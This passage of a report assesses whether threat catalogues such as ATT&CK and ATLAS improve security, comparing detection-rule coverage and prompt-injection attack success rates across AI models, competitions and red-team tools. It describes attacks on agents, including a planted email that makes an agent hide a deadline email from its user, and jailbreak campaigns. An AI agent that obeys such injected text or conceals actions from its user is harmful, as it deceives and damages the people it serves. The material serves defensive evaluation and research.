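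Virkud and colleagues found that three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, had rules for about half of ATT&CK's techniques. Sigma, a free collection of rules written by many contributors, covered 79%. It had 2,195 rules, more than twice as many as any of the products, but its contributors may not all check their rules to the same standard, so its wider coverage is not good evidence that it protects people better.

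On a coverage chart, a technique gets the same coloured box whether a product has one rule for it or many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which intruders run malicious code through trusted programs already on the computer. In each product, about a tenth of ATT&CK's techniques had just one rule.

Even a better vendor would not cover all the remaining techniques. None of the commercial products had a rule for 53 techniques, and Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of these had no effective method of detection. For 14 of those 21, MITRE warns that its own suggested method does not work well. One example is malware that checks whether it has reached the intended victim's computer before doing anything. Looking for this would mean raising an alarm whenever a program gathers information about the machine, which harmless programs do all the time.

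Other techniques happen where the product cannot detect them. Thirteen involve equipment such as cloud servers, and eight take place on someone else's systems, such as when an attacker studies a company's staff on social media. Nine depend on which applications the customer uses. Full coverage is therefore unrealistic. It is also a bad target, because although a vendor could write rules for many of these techniques, they would give the customer more false alarms without improving security.

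### Same technique, different attacks

Two products can both cover an ATT&CK technique without detecting the same attack. In technique T1048, an attacker sends stolen data out through a different channel from the one used to control the victim's computer. Elastic has a rule for T1048 that looks for email traffic on port 26, a network entry point that email does not normally use but a known family of malware does. Splunk has a rule that looks for unusual uses of nslookup, a standard program for looking up internet addresses, which attackers can misuse to smuggle out data.

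Elastic and Splunk could both truthfully tell a customer that they cover T1048, even though their rules target different methods. If a thief emailed a stolen spreadsheet through port 26, Elastic's rule would raise an alarm but Splunk's would not. If the thief instead hid the spreadsheet in a series of address lookups, Splunk's rule might catch it, but Elastic's would miss it.

Different labels can also hide similar rules. Elastic has a rule for nslookup that is almost identical to Splunk's, but files it under T1071, a technique that concerns how attackers communicate with a computer they control. So Elastic might well catch the thief who used address lookups, though nobody could tell this from its coverage of T1048. The same event would look like data theft to an analyst using Splunk, and like someone controlling the machine to an analyst using Elastic.

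Such disagreements were common. For 19 of the 37 threats that Virkud and colleagues compared, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%. Some disagreement is expected, because a criminal group does many things and each product may look for a different one. But in cases like nslookup, the vendors described the same behaviour in different but reasonable ways.

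MITRE replies that it never meant ATT&CK to be a score, and it tells users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. A MITRE staff member told the researchers that varied labels might even be good. On this view, ATT&CK is a shared language for describing attacks, and an experienced analyst can handle two descriptions of one event as a reader handles synonyms.

This is a fair defence of MITRE, and Virkud and colleagues largely accept it. They blame the way the industry works, since vendors need something to advertise and customers need a way to compare products. But the defence does not help customers who misread coverage figures. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its clients took 90% coverage to mean they were "90% secure". The inconsistent labels also make a shared language less useful, especially for less experienced analysts, who rely on the label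 to understand what the attacker is trying to do.

ATT&CK has clearly succeeded as a language, because vendors now attach its labels to nearly all their detection rules. Virkud and colleagues did not test whether those labels help analysts stop attacks sooner. ATT&CK has no result comparable to the 29 days that disclosure saved or the federal agencies' better record on deadlines.

### Which of these features does an AI technique entry have?

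Disclosure and the KEV list have better evidence behind them partly because their results are easier to measure. A patch has a release date, and a scanner can check whether a server still runs the old version. But the same features also make disclosed flaws and KEV entries easy to act on. Someone has a specific item to deal with, a fix is available or the supplier can make one, there is a deadline, and others can check whether the work is done. A technique entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, has few of these features.

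| | Specific item | Available fix | Deadline | Way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | A flaw in a named product | The supplier can usually make one | The planned publication date | The patch is public |
| KEV entry | A numbered flaw in a named product | Required for listing | Yes, for federal agencies | Scans and regular reports |
| ATT&CK technique | A general method with many variations | Sometimes a partial defence | None | Coverage charts, which count rules |
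| ATLAS technique | A general method with many variations | A list of defences of unknown strength | None | Tests, though passing is not proof of safety |

The entry for indirect prompt injection does not name DeskHelp, the parcel company's fictional assistant, so somebody at the company has to notice that it applies. The company can choose from several defences, but none is as complete as upgrading to a repaired version. Nobody outside the company will ask in two weeks whether it has acted. Even if every hostile email the company tests on DeskHelp fails, the next one may still work.

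An AI flaw can have all four features if it reaches the KEV list. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft's Copilot by sending an email, had a CVE number and a fix but no known attacks, so it would not have qualified. Listing it would have achieved little anyway, because Microsoft had already repaired its servers and customers had nothing to install.

A deadline is possible even without a complete fix. Under the 2021 directive, federal agencies that could not patch a system had to disconnect it. The equivalent for DeskHelp would be to cut off its access to the refund spreadsheet until the company found a safer design, even though this would make the assistant less useful.

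A company can also add the missing features itself. It could list every assistant that reads messages from strangers, limit each one to the files for the sender's own case, set a date for the change and have a program check the permissions every night. The technique entry would then lead to a task that one person can finish and another can verify. The nightly check would show whether DeskHelp could still open the spreadsheet, though not whether the company was safe from prompt injection in general.

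## Have AI systems become harder to attack since their attacks were catalogued?

Prompt injection is a good test case because ATLAS, OWASP and NIST all list it and several AI companies measure how well their models resist it. These companies publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model does what the attacker wants.

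An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would almost always include a success, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

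### Success rates on the same test

Anthropic publishes the most detail. In mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, it reported results for four uses of its models, OpenAI for one and Google for none. The clearest evidence of change therefore concerns one company's models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic compared the model with Opus 4.8, which dates from May. These are the results without additional safeguards:

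| Test | Attempts per scenario | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's mixed scenarios | 1 | Chance of success | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's mixed scenarios | 15 | Chance of at least one success | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Writing code | 200 | Share of attempts that worked | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Controlling a computer | 200 | Share of attempts that worked | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Browsing the web | 10 | Share of attempts that worked | 31.5% | 3.70% |

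Attack success rates fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 13, depending on the test. The improvement may have begun earlier. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, the February model, controlled a computer, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The second figure is consistent with 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later test also had 14, so both tests probably used the same scenarios. In the later test, attackers succeeded in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5.

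The coding results show the danger of comparing results across system cards. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in its coding test, whereas 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker or different scenarios would better explain the gap, since Anthropic's models are unlikely to have become so much worse at resisting attacks in three months while improving at everything else.

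Newer models aren't always harder to attack. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but did better in the browsing test, with an attack success rate of 0.93%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's mixed scenarios, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% and 20.8% of the time, respectively.

### The same model on a harder test

A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, gives new results for Opus 5. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time, up from 2.0% in the earlier results. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and for the first time the test included "fallbacks", in which a filter for dangerous requests passes some of them to an older model. The old figure for Opus 5 is therefore not comparable with new figures for other models.

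The results changed even more in the coding test. Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's existing automated attacker had a success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5, while a new one, trained for longer on more varied attacks, had a success rate of 90.93%. The new attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic's "probes", which inspect incoming text for hidden instructions, reduced its success rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

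Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. This point is reasonable for an assistant one company has built for itself, but weaker for a product like DeskHelp, the fictional assistant that answers a parcel company's email. If thousands of companies could buy DeskHelp, an attacker could buy it too and practise in private for as long as necessary.

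The fallbacks also exposed users to attacks. In the older coding test, a filter meant to prevent misuse of Fable 5.1 for hacking sent 95% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks on those requests worked 9.77% of the time, while none worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Different tests can rank the same models differently. On Gray Swan's test in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was the hardest of three GPT-5.6 models to attack and Luna the easiest. In August, OpenAI's own tests of attacks hidden in outside content gave the reverse order, with success rates of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The networking company Cisco found that the models that best resisted a single hostile message did not always best resist a whole conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier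 models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the example of GPT-5.4, against which attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% over a conversation.

### Public competitions

Competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break a model, so they may find attacks that a company's own staff would miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model produced every kind of forbidden behaviour. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, they elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours on the first attempt, depending on the model, and nearly all of them within ten attempts for most models.

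In 2026, Anthropic retired a test built from this competition because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. This was probably the test on which attackers with 100 attempts had succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5. If so, the improvement is large.

The next competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder for attackers because they had to make an agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

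The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose steadily throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

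Across all models, attackers succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. AI systems may have improved despite the similar rates, because the second competition used different models and scenarios and also required attackers to hide what they had done. The rates also don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation and told them exactly which action to cause, but allowed only one message per attempt. A real attacker would usually know less, but might be able to send a second message after seeing the reply.

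By December 2026, models differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's latest results, in which attackers with 15 attempts beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Google rose from last among the 13 models in the earlier competition to first here, which suggests real progress even though the tests differ.

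Participants in new competitions continue to find weaknesses. Gray Swan relaunched its contests for AI agents in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In a contest that ended on 27 November, participants broke all 24 models, with success rates from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates are not comparable with those for prompt injection alone, because Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks.

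Published defences have performed poorly against attackers who adapt to them. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attackers easily bypassed defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

### Did the catalogues cause the improvement?

The leading models have become harder to attack with prompt injection, at least on fixed tests. It isn't obvious from the timing that the catalogues helped much. ATLAS and OWASP both listed prompt injection in 2023, but Gray Swan could still break the best model on its test most of the time in late 2025. Developers had known about the attack since 2022, so they probably needed something other than a catalogue entry to stop it.

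The prompt injection sections of Anthropic's two system cards refer to research papers and Gray Swan's competition, but not to ATLAS or OWASP. This is what one would expect if other influences mattered more than the catalogues. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's engineers never used a catalogue, because a system card reports test results, not the history of every design decision.

Better training is the most convincing of these explanations. Attack success rates fell sharply between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 even without additional safeguards, so something about the model itself must have changed. Greater general ability probably doesn't explain the drop on its own, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, also credits companies' efforts to train models to resist these attacks.

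More training examples do not guarantee better resistance. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words. A catalogue could help by showing which kinds of attack are missing, but the category "indirect prompt injection" may be too broad for this because it covers almost every hostile email or web page.

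Company red teams are another explanation, and they can supply the variety that training needs. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tried it on the competition's scenarios. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. An automated attacker can also keep testing a model after each change, which would be expensive with people.

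Companies also receive attacks directly from outsiders. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks that had worked on its models, and gave the full collection to British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, which worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. The collection resembles the "disclosure datasets" that Bieringer and colleagues proposed, and it is more useful for training than a catalogue entry because it includes the exact text that worked. Reports of single flaws, such as EchoLeak, probably helped less with the general problem because each concerned one product.

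Finally, developers have added safeguards outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes several from Microsoft, including a way of separating untrusted text from instructions and FIDES, a system that enforces fixed rules about where information may go. FIDES is meant to block indirect prompt injection even if the model is fooled, and restricted permissions work on the same principle.

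### Signs that organisations use the catalogues

In April 2026 the software consultancy Thoughtworks put ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its guide to new technology. The category is for things worth investigating, and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". This is one company's judgement, not a measure of how many organisations use ATLAS. Even widespread use would not be strong evidence that AI systems had become harder to attack, since the widespread use of ATT&CK did not show that companies stopped more attacks.

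Some vendors advertise their coverage of ATLAS, and Infosecurity Magazine describes AIDEFEND, a collection of defences against the threats in ATLAS and similar catalogues. These products show that the catalogues affect how companies organise and sell protection, but not that a defence exists because of an entry, since a vendor can build a filter first and look up the matching technique later. A dated design document that cited an ATLAS entry as the reason for a change would be better evidence.

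Incidents are also hard to interpret. The victims of the second ShadowRay campaign had left their clusters exposed despite the ATLAS case study, but they had not followed the supplier's own instructions either.

Anthropic's tests come closer to a controlled comparison because they run the same attacks with and without the kinds of safeguards ATLAS recommends. One safeguard inspects incoming text and another blocks dangerous actions. In the browsing test, together they cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Opus 5. The Opus 5 result led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

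That headline overstates the result, which was zero successes in 1,290 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.2%, and at that rate an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. The comparison is still good evidence that these safeguards work against the attacks in the test, but it does not show that Anthropic learned about them from ATLAS.

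### What attack tests would miss

A defender of the catalogues could fairly object that these tests of models miss the catalogues' effects on the companies that use them. A model's developer employs specialists who read research papers and run their own attacks, but the parcel company's engineers may first learn about prompt injection from a catalogue. If they then prevent DeskHelp from opening the refund spreadsheet, they have made the company safer without changing any model's results in Gray Swan's tests.

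Catalogues may also influence the tests themselves. Maia Hamin of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Dziemian's co-author, appears to be the same Hamin who led NIST's new draft taxonomy. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the research non-profit FAR.AI went further and turned a catalogue into a test. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. It then made 1,500 attacks on each of four models, looking for "universal" jailbreaks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

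Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but more than $14,000 of attempts found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used its own list, but ATLAS could serve the same purpose. Buyers could use such a test to reject a weak product, which would give the developer a commercial reason to improve it. A contract requirement would probably do more than a website warning, because someone would check whether the supplier had met it.

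The same experiment also supports the sceptics. The techniques were public, but only two of the four developers had already learned to resist them. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron raises the same doubt about prompt injection, since Nvidia could read ATLAS as easily as Google could and had taken part in the original threat matrix in 2020. Knowing about an attack is not enough to defend against it, though the developers of the weaker models might have done worse without public lists.

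Sceptics can add that prompt injection has been catalogued but nobody can completely fix it. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says it is impossible to prevent in general, but accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might separate instructions from untrusted text. If that worked, the model's designers would deserve the credit, not the people who catalogued the attack.

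A catalogue entry for an attack with no complete fix can still be useful because it may lead a company to restrict what its agent can do, though the catalogue cannot force the company to act. Willison still advises against using an agent wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage, even after about 6,000 attacks failed in one case.

The sceptics better explain why models improved, because training, red teams and shared attacks all act directly on the model. The defenders' argument is about the products that other companies build with those models, so attack success rates for models can't show whether it is right.

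### A study that could decide it

Researchers could introduce a catalogue to comparable product teams at different times. Suppose 24 teams at several companies are each building an assistant like DeskHelp, with the same model and similar tools. All the teams would first learn the same method of threat modelling. Every month for six months, four randomly chosen teams would receive the ATLAS entries on agents and half a day of training in using them. Teams still waiting would spend the same half day on a general security exercise, so that extra time spent thinking about security could not alone explain any difference.

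Staggered dates would make it possible to compare teams with and without the catalogue in the same month. The teams still waiting would show what would probably have happened anyway. If every team had received the catalogue on the same day, nobody could separate its effect from other improvements around that time. If attackers could at first break 40% of scenarios in both groups, and the figure later fell to 25% for teams with the catalogue and 34% for those still waiting, the catalogue would account for about nine percentage points of the improvement.

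The main outcome would be the share of scenarios in which an automated attacker made the assistant do something forbidden within 200 attempts. The researchers would use the same scenarios and attacker every month, keep them secret from the teams, and run the test without knowing which teams had the catalogue. They would also measure how many ordinary customer requests each assistant handled correctly, because an assistant that did nothing would get a perfect security score.

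The experiment would have to use the same model throughout. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced some attack success rates by more than 90% in two months, and a drop that large would hide almost any effect of a catalogue. With a fixed test, teams might also learn to stop only familiar attacks. The researchers could therefore run a second test halfway through, when 12 teams had the catalogue and 12 did not, using a stronger attacker that had practised on each assistant.

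The main threat to validity is that waiting teams could read ATLAS on their own, since it is public, or hear about it from colleagues. This would make the two groups more alike and the catalogue look less useful than it is. The researchers could reduce this risk by giving the catalogue to all the teams in a company at once and asking every team each month what it had read. With so few companies, though, they could detect only a large effect.

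MITRE could help by showing new entries to randomly chosen companies a few months before publishing them. Other companies would have to wait, although they might learn of the same attacks elsewhere. MITRE should do this only with techniques that no attacker is known to have used, because it would be wrong to withhold a warning about an attack already under way.
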